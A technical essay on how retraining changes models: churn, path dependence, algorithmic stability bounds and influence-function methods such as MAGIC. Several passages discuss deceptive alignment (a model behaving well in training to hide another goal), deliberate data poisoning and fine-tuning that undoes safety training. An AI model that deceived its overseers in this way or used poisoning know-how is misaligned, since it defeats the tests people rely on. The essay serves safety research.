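Developers often retrain models on updated data. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) describes a resulting nuisance called *churn*, in which many predictions change between right and wrong with no net improvement. Churn makes a safety test of the old version a poorer guide to the new one. Explanations of how a model works are also less useful if they no longer hold after the next retraining.

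If a model's sensitivity to its training data were bounded, its developer could work out how many examples can be replaced before old test results stop being reliable. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of a set of test prompts, and its developer won't release any model that exceeds 2%. If replacing one training example, with the seed fixed, can change this rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, the developer can replace 1,000 examples and know without a new test that the model is within the limit. If the rate starts at 1.99%, the developer can replace only ten. The bound wouldn't stop further replacements from pushing the model over the limit.

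The two models must behave similarly in the ways that matter, and similar scores on an ordinary test don't establish this. In an experiment described in *How transparency changed over time*, researchers trained several versions of each model that differed only in their random starting parameters. The versions scored almost identically on the standard test set. On stress tests, which included measuring responses to irrelevant changes in the input, their scores sometimes varied by ten times as much.

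One could object that none of this matters, because developers can test every new model after training it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a broader version of this objection, that trial and error has brought machine learning this far with little theory and may be enough for alignment too. They reply that engineers improved the steam engine by tinkering until rising pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents, and safe design came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is a reason to expect that trial and error will eventually stop being enough, but it doesn't show that the missing theory would be about smooth training.

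Hubinger (2022) raises a more direct problem with testing in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk about models that behave well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. During training, such a model would behave exactly like one that had the intended goal, so behavioural tests couldn't distinguish them. Smoothness doesn't solve this serious problem. If a measurement can't detect deception in the current model, knowing that it will barely change after retraining doesn't help us detect deception in the next one.

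Testing a model directly gives better evidence about it than extrapolating from its predecessor. Prediction is more useful before training, when a developer has to choose among many datasets and can try only a few. Bounded sensitivity is most useful for tests that are too slow or expensive to repeat for every minor update, such as a long investigation by outside experts.

Kulveit (2022) makes a related argument about AI progress as a whole in *Continuity assumptions*. If abilities grow continuously, there should be intermediate systems, such as ones that try to deceive people but do it badly, and researchers could learn from these before facing more capable ones. If abilities jump, lessons from weaker systems may not carry over. Kulveit distinguishes a true jump from a steep but continuous rise, and warns that continuity does not imply safety. A smooth training map wouldn't guarantee this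 kind of continuity, because generations of systems differ in size and method as well as in data. Developers also build only a limited number of systems, so a continuous rise steep enough to fit between two systems would look like a jump to them.

### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, ask how much a model's behaviour depends on details of its training, such as the random seed, the order in which it learns things, and small differences in the setup. They call this *path dependence*. When it is low, similar training runs all arrive at essentially the same solution, but when it is high, small changes can make the final model act quite differently in unfamiliar situations.

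There is evidence for both high and low path dependence. In his talk, Hubinger describes repeated fine-tunings of BERT, an early language model, on the same data. Some of the resulting models responded to unfamiliar kinds of input in almost the same way, and others in completely different ways. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites *grokking*, in which a network trained on arithmetic seems for a long time to learn nothing general and then converges on the exact algorithm, apparently regardless of what it was doing before. At the time of the talk, he thought low path dependence slightly more likely. In discussing the later article, he agreed with a reader that path dependence probably varies from one training process to another, which would mean developers could choose it.

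Hebbar and Hubinger see one clear safety advantage in low path dependence, which is that different laboratories could follow roughly the same procedure and get equally well aligned models. High path dependence also has benefits, because properties that a model acquires early tend to persist. A developer can check the model halfway through training, while it is still simple, and expect the result to hold at the end. Early corrections are also more likely to last. With low path dependence, a late reorganisation of the network could remove a safe tendency that had looked settled.

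This property differs from stability under changes in the data. In the earlier example of a loss with two minima, the run that started at θ = 0.5 was stable under such changes, but a run that started on the other side of the hill would have reached the other minimum. Continuity within one run makes a mid-training check reliable, and a smooth training map neither requires nor guarantees that continuity.

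### Limiting the damage from bad examples

The fourth premise follows almost directly from the definition. If replacing one example can change a measurement by at most K, then replacing m examples can change it by at most mK. With K = 0.001, ten malicious examples can raise the probability of a harmful answer by at most one percentage point. With a thousand, the bound allows a rise from 0 to 1, so it rules nothing out. Bounded sensitivity therefore protects against a limited number of bad examples, and that number depends on K.

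Koh and Liang's experiment shows how vulnerable a model can be when K is not small. Their classifier had 1,800 training images and correctly identified 591 of 600 test images. For each of these 591, they looked for invisible changes to the training images that would make the retrained classifier misclassify that test image. Altering one training image was enough for 57% of the test images, and altering two was enough for 77%. With ten altered images, they succeeded for all but one. They expected such attacks to become harder as datasets grow, and experiments with poisoned or narrow datasets test whether that holds for language models.

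Koh and Liang found these alterations by calculating how the loss on the test image would respond to a small change in each training image, then moving the pixels in the most damaging direction. Developers can use the same kind of calculation to forecast the effect of a data change. Smoothness can therefore help both defenders and attackers who know enough about the model and its data. A smooth but very sensitive training map would be easy to predict and to manipulate.

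Limiting the influence of each training example also limits the influence of good ones, including rare examples that a model needs to handle unusual cases. It would also restrict alignment, since fine-tuning uses a comparatively small dataset to make a large change in behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that further fine-tuning can easily undo current safety training. Making a model less responsive to small datasets could protect its safety training, but it could also make that training harder to do.

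### Combining stability with other requirements

Stability can't be the only goal, since a procedure that ignores its data is perfectly stable. A stable procedure that does learn from its data may still reliably produce a harmful model. Hubinger believes that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. If he is right and training is also stable, every laboratory that trained in a similar way would get a deceptive model, and small corrections to the data wouldn't help. Researchers could at least study the fault more easily, because it would appear in every run.

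The statistician Bin Yu has long argued for stability as one requirement among several. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, set three minimum requirements for drawing trustworthy conclusions from data: the results must predict new observations, the computation must be feasible, and the conclusions must be stable. The prediction requirement rules out a procedure that ignores its data, because it would predict badly. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, apply the framework to AI, where they say many findings are hard to replicate because analysts' many choices introduce uncertainty.

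Yu and Kumbier require a conclusion to be acceptably consistent only under *appropriate* changes to the data or the method, meaning changes that someone can justify from knowledge of the subject and of the data's origin. Suppose a biologist finds clusters in a chart of gene activity and believes they represent real groups. The same clusters should then appear under any other reasonable clustering method or measure of distance. Leaving out random observations is an appropriate check if the observations are roughly independent, but not necessarily otherwise.

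The safety argument is most convincing in the same limited form. A developer would choose specific behaviours and kinds of data change, show that training responds to those changes in a regular way, and separately show that the resulting model is good. Unlike Yu's analyst, the developer would also have to include changes an attacker might make. For example, the rate at which a language model helps with dangerous requests should barely change if the developer removes a random 1% of its fine-tuning data or if someone plants ten malicious examples. It should fall substantially when the developer adds several thousand examples of refusals.

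## Stability when one training example changes

Learning theorists have studied bounded sensitivity mostly for the smallest change to a training set, which is removing or replacing one example. They wanted to know when a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. This holds when the training procedure's result barely depends on any single example. The resulting theory of *algorithmic stability* gives firm guarantees for some simple models and much weaker ones for neural networks.

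### Removing one example

Let S be a dataset of n examples drawn independently from one source, and let ℓ(A(S), z) be the loss of the trained model on an example z. *Leave-one-out stability* compares A(S) with the model that the same procedure returns after someone removes one example from S. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, distinguish several versions, which differ in where they measure the loss and in what they average over:

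| Version | Loss compared | Must hold for |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | On a new example | The average dataset and example |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | On the removed example | The average dataset |
| Error stability | Averaged over all possible examples | Every dataset |
| Uniform stability | On any example | Every dataset and every example |

In each version, the loss may change by at most some number ε. Uniform stability is the strictest, since it requires

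|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S without zᵢ), z)| ≤ ε

for every S, every i and every z. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2ε. Uniform stability is therefore a case of bounded sensitivity in which K = 2ε, the distance between datasets is the number of replaced examples, and the measurement φ is the loss on any example one cares to choose.

A learning method can be stable on average without being uniformly stable. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Removing one of 10,000 examples at random can change the label only for inputs that were closest to that example, and a random new input has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. The average change is therefore tiny, but the label may flip for an input right beside the removed example, so the classifier has no useful uniform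 stability.

Bousquet and Elisseeff also point out that if the loss records only whether an answer is right or wrong, ε must be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the procedure always returns the same classifier. They therefore apply the theory to the continuous score that determines the answer.

### A bound for regularised convex models

For one large family of models, we can calculate the stability directly. Suppose each example's loss is a *convex* function of the parameters θ, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Suppose also that the loss is L-Lipschitz, so that moving the parameters a distance r changes it by at most Lr. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty:

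F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

When we replace one example zⱼ with zⱼ′, the objective F becomes F′. Let θ minimise F and θ′ minimise F′, and let r be the distance between θ and θ′.

1. The penalty makes both objectives curve upwards in every direction at a rate of at least λ. Moving a distance r away from the minimum therefore raises the objective by at least (λ/2)r². This gives F(θ′) − F(θ) ≥ (λ/2)r² and F′(θ) − F′(θ′) ≥ (λ/2)r².
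2. Add the two inequalities. The penalty and the n − 1 shared examples cancel, because each contributes a difference to the first inequality and the opposite difference to the second. Only the two versions of the replaced example remain:

   (1/n)[ℓ(θ′, zⱼ) − ℓ(θ, zⱼ) + ℓ(θ, zⱼ′) − ℓ(θ′, zⱼ′)] ≥ λr².
3. Each of the two differences in the bracket is at most Lr, so the left-hand side is at most 2Lr/n.
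4. Hence λr² ≤ 2Lr/n, and dividing by λr gives

   r ≤ 2L/(λn).

With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, replacing any training example with any other moves the parameters by at most 0.02. The loss on any input then changes by at most L × 0.02 = 0.02.

These assumptions don't allow a better bound. For example, with a single parameter θ and the loss −zθ, where each z is −1 or 1, the solution is the mean of the z's divided by λ. Changing one z from −1 to 1 raises the mean by 2/n and so moves the solution by exactly 2/(λn).

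The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound is equally good for very large models with convex loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff use much the same argument for support vector machines and for least-squares regression with a penalty. The first step needs convexity, because a loss with a second minimum doesn't have to rise as one moves away from the first. In the earlier example with two minima, a penalty with λ = 2 would remove the hill between them and make the solution stable, but it would also move the solution at b = 0.01 from 1.005 to about 0.01.

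Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a procedure stable in their sense must depart significantly from minimising the training loss and accept a substantial number of training errors. Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which is one reason to doubt that this theory describes them.

### Why stable procedures generalise

A model *generalises* if its average loss on new examples from the same source is close to its average loss on the training examples. The difference between these two averages is the *generalisation gap*. A short swap argument connects this gap to stability.

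Suppose we draw a training set S and one extra example z′ from the same source. If we train on S and test on z′, the loss averaged over all such draws is the average loss on new examples. If we swap z′ with one of the training examples before training, the average loss on z′ is the average training loss, because z′ is now in the training set. The swap doesn't make the training set any more or less typical, since all the examples come from the same source. The average generalisation gap is therefore equal to the average difference in loss on z′ between two models whose training sets differ in one example. Uniform stability limits that difference to 2ε, so the average gap is also at most 2ε, which is 0.02 for the model above.

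A developer has only one training set, though, and it may be an unlucky one. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

new loss ≤ training loss + 2ε + (4nε + M)·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here M is the largest possible loss, and δ is the chance, over random draws of the training set, that the bound fails. The term 2ε comes from the swap argument. The last term accounts for how much the gap varies between training sets. It contains 4nε + M because replacing one example can change the gap by at most 4ε + M/n, and all n examples could have been different.

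The factor 4nε makes this bound much more demanding than the bound on the average. In the example above, removing one training point changes the loss by at most ε = 0.01, half the limit for replacing one. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 4.9, so the bound exceeds 1 and rules out no possible loss. With a penalty a hundred times heavier, λ = 1, the last term falls to about 0.06. Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák later proved a bound in which the sensitivity term has logarithmic factors in place of the factor of √n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents their result and calls uniform stability "deliberately stringent".

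A bad model can have a small gap between its performance on training examples and on new ones. A procedure that ignores its data generalises perfectly in this sense, because its model does equally badly on both.

### A weaker condition

Uniform stability is too strict to explain why many useful procedures generalise. One of the most natural of these is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the function with the lowest training loss from a fixed class. According to the lecture slides *Learning Theory*, it may fail to be uniformly stable even if the class contains only two functions. One example is the earlier procedure that chooses between "always yes" and "always no" by majority vote. If the labels are 10,001 tosses of a fair coin, the majority wins by one vote in about 1.6% of datasets, and changing one label can then reverse the choice.

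Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a form of stability that tolerates such rare cases. They define stability as continuity of the map from training sets to solutions (the training map A), and they measure it by removing one example and checking how much the loss on that example changes. Their central condition is that this change stays within a small bound with high probability, and that both the bound and the probability of exceeding it shrink to zero as the dataset grows. In the coin-toss example, the share of datasets with such a close vote does shrink to zero.

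For empirical risk minimisation, this condition is necessary and sufficient for *consistency*, which means that the expected loss approaches the lowest that any function in the class can achieve as the amount of data grows, whatever the source of the data. For procedures in general, Mukherjee and colleagues also require that removing an example barely changes either the training loss or the expected loss. They prove that the three conditions together suffice for generalisation.

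Mukherjee and colleagues use a peculiar training procedure to show why the central condition isn't enough by itself. Given an even number of training examples, the procedure produces a model that answers 1 on each of them and −1 everywhere else. Given an odd number, it produces the reverse. Removing one example flips the model's answer everywhere except at that example, so the leave-one-out check finds no change. Yet the model is either right on all the training data and wrong everywhere else, or the reverse. Bousquet and Elisseeff had claimed that a condition equivalent to this check was sufficient, but Mukherjee and colleagues found the error in their proof.

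A training procedure can also generalise without being stable. Suppose a procedure answers 1 for every input when the number of training examples is even, and −1 when it is odd. It generalises because its answers don't depend on whether an input was in the training set, but removing any one example reverses all of them. Good performance on held-out data is therefore not evidence that a training procedure is stable.

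### Stochastic gradient descent

The bound for regularised models applies to the exact minimum of the objective, but developers usually stop training before reaching it. Training also involves random choices. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the definitions of stability to randomised algorithms. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) analysed *stochastic gradient descent*, which uses a random example or minibatch at each step.

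They imagine two runs on datasets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same parameters and pick examples in the same random order, one per step. Let η be the step size and g the distance between the two sets of parameters, which is zero at first. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL, so g grows by at most 2ηL. Otherwise both runs use the same example, but they may compute its gradient at different parameters, and the effect on g depends on the shape of the loss:

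| Shape of the loss | Effect of a shared example on g | Bound on the change in loss after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Cannot increase it | (2L²/n) × sum of the step sizes |
| Curving upwards at a rate of at least γ | Multiplies it by at most 1 − ηγ | 2L²/(γn) |
| Non-convex, with step size at most c/t at step t | Multiplies it by at most 1 + ηβ | Roughly T^(βc/(βc+1))/n |

All three bounds assume that the loss is β-smooth in the parameters, and the first two also limit the step size. In the convex case, with L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes over 10,000 examples, the loss changes by at most 0.2. Training for twice as long doubles the bound, which explains the paper's title. If the loss is strongly convex, for example because of a penalty, the steps that the two runs share bring their parameters closer together, and the bound no longer depends on the length of training.

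In the non-convex case, shared steps can push the runs apart. Hardt and colleagues limit this by shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/t. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, which happens within the first t steps with probability at most t/n. The steps are therefore usually small by the time the runs separate. With c = L = 1, 10,000 examples and 100,000 steps, the full bound is about 0.09 if β = 1. If β = 9, it is about 3.8, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

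Deep networks fit these assumptions badly. Steps that shrink like 1/t soon become too small to make much progress, and Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that developers rarely use them. In the paper's experiment, an image classifier trained faster and reached better accuracy with steps proportional to 1/√t than with 1/t steps. ReLU networks also violate the smoothness assumption, because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero.

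If the step size stays constant instead, the factor 1 + ηβ compounds, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. A better proof can't remove this growth without further assumptions, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed a smooth non-convex loss for which the instability itself grows exponentially. The earlier run that started on top of the hill showed such growth on a small scale, with sensitivity rising by about 10% per step. The run that started at 0.5 settled into a minimum and became stable. The general bound has to allow for growth like the first run's at every step, even if real training mostly resembles the second.

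### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work replaces the worst case with assumptions closer to real networks. Ma and colleagues study *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Rescaling the weights therefore doesn't change a yes-or-no classification, which depends only on their direction. How fast the direction changes depends on the size of the weights, so a run whose steps shrink like 1/√t can have a direction that changes as if they shrank like 1/t. They use this to prove a stability bound for more practical step sizes. They assume noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half of the lowest loss achievable on new data, which excludes networks that fit their training data perfectly.

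Other researchers have improved generalisation bounds without improving stability. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, report that earlier stability-based bounds for deep networks required smooth activation functions and grew exponentially with depth. Their bound covers ReLU networks and grows only as the sixth power of depth. However, it requires enormously wide networks, and doubling the depth multiplies the required width by more than 65,000. The proof limits how well the networks that training can reach could fit random labels, so it bounds the generalisation gap but not the effect of replacing an example. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) proves a bound that shrinks as n^(−2/3) by analysing a version of training with added noise.

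*Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) gives a negative result for training in which a computer rounds every update to a fixed grid. Suppose the grid spacing is 0.01, the step size is 0.01, and each example z is 0 or 1 with loss −zθ. If 5,000 of 10,000 examples are ones, gradient descent on the full dataset computes an update of 0.005, which is halfway between two grid points and rounds to 0 under the paper's rule. Changing one of the zeros to a one raises the update to 0.005001, which rounds to 0.01. After 1,000 steps, θ is still 0 in the first run but 10 in the second. Without rounding, the two values would differ by only 0.001.

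The loss here is convex, and even in a large dataset, one training example can change which way a number is rounded. This happens less often as the dataset grows, so the average generalisation gap still shrinks. Training on one randomly chosen example at each step also helps, because most steps are then identical in the two runs. Networks usually train with floating-point numbers, whose spacing varies with their size, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it shows that a proof of stability for exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that a computer runs.

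### Rare behaviour and larger changes

A bound on average loss gives little protection against rare failures. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, and a model starts complying with all such requests, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 when each failure has a loss of 1. The bound in the example above allows a rise two thousand times larger. Consistency doesn't help either, because a consistent procedure may return either of two functions that have equally low expected loss but respond differently to these prompts.

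Uniform stability would limit this change, because it applies to every input separately. In the regularised convex model, replacing one example cannot change the loss on the weapon prompt by more than 0.02. The same reasoning applies to any measurement that changes at a limited rate as the parameters move. For a large network trained in the ordinary way, we have neither a small enough bound on how far the parameters move nor a useful limit on that rate. Adding noise during training, as in differential privacy, can enforce a related guarantee, but it reduces accuracy somewhat.

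The bound grows with the number of replacements. In the convex model, it reaches 2 when 100 of the 10,000 examples change, which makes it uninformative if the loss cannot exceed 1. The uniform bound holds even if an attacker chooses the replacements, but the link to generalisation doesn't, because the swap argument works only when all the examples come from the same source.

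## Predicting the effect of a data change from influence functions

Stability bounds limit the effect of every change of a given size, but a developer choosing between two datasets needs to estimate the effect of one particular change. An *influence function*, the derivative of the model output function f with respect to the data weights, can provide this estimate. Hampel introduced the idea to statistics in 1974. If training finds the exact minimum of a loss, the derivative has a short formula. For neural networks, researchers either approximate that formula or differentiate through every step of training. The second method can be far more accurate.

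### The derivative at a minimum

Suppose training returns the parameters θ that minimise the weighted loss Σwⱼℓⱼ(θ), where ℓⱼ is the loss on example j. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

Σwⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ) = 0.

If we raise the weight wᵢ slightly, this sum changes in two ways. The gradient of example i counts for more, and the parameters move, which changes the gradients of all the examples. The *Hessian* H describes the second effect. It is the table of second derivatives of the weighted loss, so the entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the jth part of the gradient changes as the kth parameter increases. With a single parameter, H is just the curvature of the loss. The gradient has to stay at zero, so the two changes must cancel:

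∇ℓᵢ + H · dθ/dwᵢ = 0, and therefore dθ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

For a measurement φ, the chain rule then gives df/dwᵢ = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) explains that this formula requires an invertible H and parameters at a local minimum. It describes only how that minimum moves, not other minima.

For the line fitted to (1,1), (2,2) and the mistyped (3,6), the curvature is H = 2(1 + 4 + 9) = 28. At the fitted slope of 1.643, the gradient of the third point's loss is 2 · 3 · (3 · 1.643 − 6), or about −6.43, so dθ/dw₃ = 6.43/28 = 0.230. This matches the rate found earlier and predicts that removing the point would lower the slope to 1.413, while the true slope after removal is 1.

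The prediction falls short because the third point supplies 18 of the 28 units of curvature. Removing it makes the loss much flatter, so the minimum moves further. Statisticians call this share, 18/28 = 9/14, the point's *leverage*. Dividing the derivative by one minus the leverage gives 0.230/(5/14) = 0.643, and the predicted slope becomes exactly 1.

Adding further terms to the prediction gives the same correction. The first term of the Taylor series lowers the slope by 0.230, the second by 0.148 and the third by 0.095. Each term is 9/14 of the one before, and the full series adds up to 0.643.

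The correction is exact for squared error in any linear model. It usually makes little difference when there are many more examples than parameters, because the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples and one parameter, the average leverage is 0.0001. But a linear model with as many parameters as examples can fit every point perfectly. Every gradient is then zero and every leverage is 1, so the derivative is zero for every example and the correction divides zero by zero. Large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly are closer to this case.

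### Approximations for neural networks

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017. For a network with ten million parameters, the Hessian H has 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store or invert, so researchers use approximations. *EK-FAC* treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices. *TRAK* approximates the network near its final parameters with a linear model.

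A network's Hessian is also usually not invertible, because the loss is completely flat in some directions. A common remedy is to add a small number to each diagonal entry of H. Kreer and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to penalising movement away from the trained parameters. The estimate then describes a model held close to those parameters, which may differ greatly from a model retrained from scratch.

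In their summary of how well such approximations work, Ilyas and Engstrom cite Basu, Pope and Feizi's *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) among the studies in which estimates correlated only moderately with the results of retraining. They also cite Bae, Ng and colleagues' *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), which raises the deeper problem that, in deep networks, the approximations can have large errors and may measure something other than what the researcher intended.

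### Datamodels and additivity

One can also estimate influence without derivatives. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained many models on random subsets of the data and recorded each one's output on a test example. They then fitted a simple function, or *datamodel*, that predicts the output from the list of included examples. A linear datamodel assigns each training example a score and predicts the output by adding the scores of the examples in the subset. It can approximate the output well, at least after averaging over the randomness of training, but fitting it requires training a great many models.

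Linear datamodels and influence functions both assume *additivity*, meaning that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their individual effects. Nobody expects additivity to hold exactly for a network, but *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) credits Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2023) with an argument that it should nearly hold for random subsets. They treat f as a function of n yes-or-no choices, one for each example, and apply the mathematics of such functions.

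An output that is stable under random changes to the data must be mostly additive. Suppose we make one dataset by including each example with probability one half, and a second by keeping each of these choices with probability one half and otherwise choosing again at random. If the output f is additive, its values on the two datasets have a correlation of 0.5 over many such pairs. Any part of f that depends on combinations of two examples has a correlation of only 0.25, because both choices have to carry over, and combinations of three give 0.125.

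If the measured correlation is 0.45 and a share s of the variation in f is additive, then 0.45 ≤ 0.5s + 0.25(1 − s). So s is at least 0.8, and a sum of individual scores can explain at least 80% of the variation. If f changed unpredictably with every small change in the dataset, the correlation would be close to zero and a sum of individual scores would explain little of the variation. The argument concerns averages over random subsets, so the sum can still predict f poorly for a particular subset.

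### Differentiating through training

The formula for a minimum can be badly wrong if training stops elsewhere. In the earlier loss with two minima, when b = 0, a run that starts at the top of the hill stays there. The Hessian there is −1, and the formula gives dθ/db = −1, which is the derivative of the hilltop's position as it moves left with increasing b. But the run's endpoint moves right, and its derivative after 50 steps is 116.

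*MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, avoids this error by calculating the derivative of the training run itself. We can do the same by hand for a short run. Take the line with the mistyped point, start at θ = 0, and make two steps of gradient descent with step size 0.01. The slope goes to 0.46 and then to 0.791. To find how the final slope depends on the third point's weight, we work backwards:

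1. In the second step, the third point pushes the slope up by 0.277 per unit of weight, which is −0.01 times its gradient at θ = 0.46.
2. In the first step, it pushes the slope up by 0.36 per unit of weight. The second step shrinks any difference in slope to 0.72 of its size, so 0.259 of this remains at the end.
3. The derivative is the sum, 0.277 + 0.259 = 0.536.

The formula for a minimum gives 0.230, which is correct only once training has converged.

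For a network, sₜ again stands for the state of training at step t, and T is the number of steps. MAGIC goes through the steps in reverse, keeping track of Δₜ, the effect of a small change in sₜ on the measurement. It starts from the gradient of φ at the final state, Δ_T = ∇φ(s_T). At each step it calculates how the data weights affect the measurement through that step alone, then uses the chain rule to turn Δₜ₊₁ into Δₜ. Adding up these effects over all steps gives the exact derivative of f with respect to every data weight. One backward pass therefore gives a score for each training example, and the sum of the scores in any group predicts the effect of removing that group.

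The backward pass needs the states in reverse order, but storing all of them takes far too much space. Engstrom and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called *REPLAY*, which saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. For example, if training takes 1,024 steps, REPLAY can divide them into 32 segments of 32 steps and save only the state at the start of each. It reruns the last segment to recover its states, goes through them in reverse order, deletes them, and then does the same for the previous segment.

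For T training steps, with k segments at each level of division, REPLAY stores about k·log_k(T) states and needs as much computation as 1 + log_k(T) training runs. For 1,024 steps, that is about 64 states and three runs with k = 32, or about 20 states and 11 runs with k = 2. The order of the examples and every other random choice must stay fixed so that rerunning a segment reproduces exactly the same states.

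### Tests by retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom evaluate predictions with the *linear datamodeling score*. They draw many equal-sized random subsets of the training data and retrain the model without each subset, keeping the seed fixed. For each test example, they compute the Spearman correlation between the true losses of these models and the predicted losses. This correlation depends only on the order of the values, so the score is 1 if the two orders agree exactly and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance. They average the score over many test examples.

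On this test, MAGIC achieved the correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 mentioned earlier for random 1% removals. The 0.96 is an average over 50 test images for ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs in ten classes. Earlier methods scored about 0.25. The 0.97 is for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned it on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, using *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They then predicted the model's loss on 32 exam questions, where earlier methods did no better than chance.

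The score doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so a method that made every effect ten times too large could still score 1. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore also plotted predicted losses against true ones for randomly chosen test examples. MAGIC's predictions were close to the true losses, while those of the earlier methods were so far off that they had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot.

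Accuracy declined as the share of removed data rose towards 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature in f, which makes a straight line a worse guide further from the full dataset. Chen and colleagues measured the decline for removals of up to 5%, using 300 retrained models for each share and 500 test examples. They averaged over ten seeds for the image classifier and four for a language model with 92 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on short stories:

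| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but fine-tuning on these stories was almost perfectly linear over this range.

A separate group (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main result in *Bergson*, a paper on open-source software for such calculations. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.983. *SOURCE*, which approximates the same derivative by dividing training into a few segments, scored 0.387, and EK-FAC scored 0.257. Much of the earlier difficulty in predicting the effects of data therefore came from poor estimates of the derivative.

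These experiments are good evidence that training can be locally predictable. If the seed is fixed and the training procedure is adjusted to be smooth where necessary, the loss on a test example changes almost linearly with small random removals of training data. The prediction applies to that seed, but averaging over several seeds gives a prediction for the procedure in general.

### The cost of many test questions

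MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each measurement, and in practice each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time hardly grows with the number of test images, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. Using MAGIC to make separate predictions for 500 images would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

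A developer who cares only about the average loss on those 500 images can use that average as the measurement and run just one pass. Chen and colleagues also combine losses to save computation when someone wants separate predictions. They run each pass on a carefully chosen weighted combination of the test losses, then estimate the individual influences from the results. With 50 passes for 500 test examples, their best method scored 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model after 1% removals. With 100 passes, the scores rose to 0.45 and 0.55. These scores are higher than those of other methods using the same number of passes, but far below those from all 500 passes.

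### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian by considering a whole distribution of parameters. Suppose the probability of each θ is proportional to exp(−Σwᵢℓᵢ(θ)), so that parameters with a low loss are more likely. Differentiating the average of φ under this distribution with respect to wᵢ gives

d E[φ]/dwᵢ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the loss on a training example and the loss on a test question rise and fall together as the parameters vary, then giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the test question.

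For the line, the slope's distribution is normal with mean 1.643 and variance 1/28. The covariance between the third point's loss and the slope is −6.43/28, so the Bayesian influence is 0.230, the same as the classical derivative. The two can differ when the loss isn't quadratic, and the covariance still exists when H has no inverse.

To apply this to a trained network, Kreer and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the parameters near their trained values. They then run gradient descent with added noise, record the losses as the parameters change, and calculate the covariances. In retraining tests on CIFAR-10, the method did about as well as EK-FAC, and slightly better on smaller datasets. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the distribution.

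For the largest language models they tried, the method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. Retraining these models to check the predictions would have taken too much compute, so they compared only the methods' computing requirements. In a later presentation, Kreer and colleagues list a model size of about three billion parameters and the choice of settings among the method's limitations. The method could greatly reduce the compute needed for attribution in large models, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts the effect of retraining them.

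### Influence on a concept

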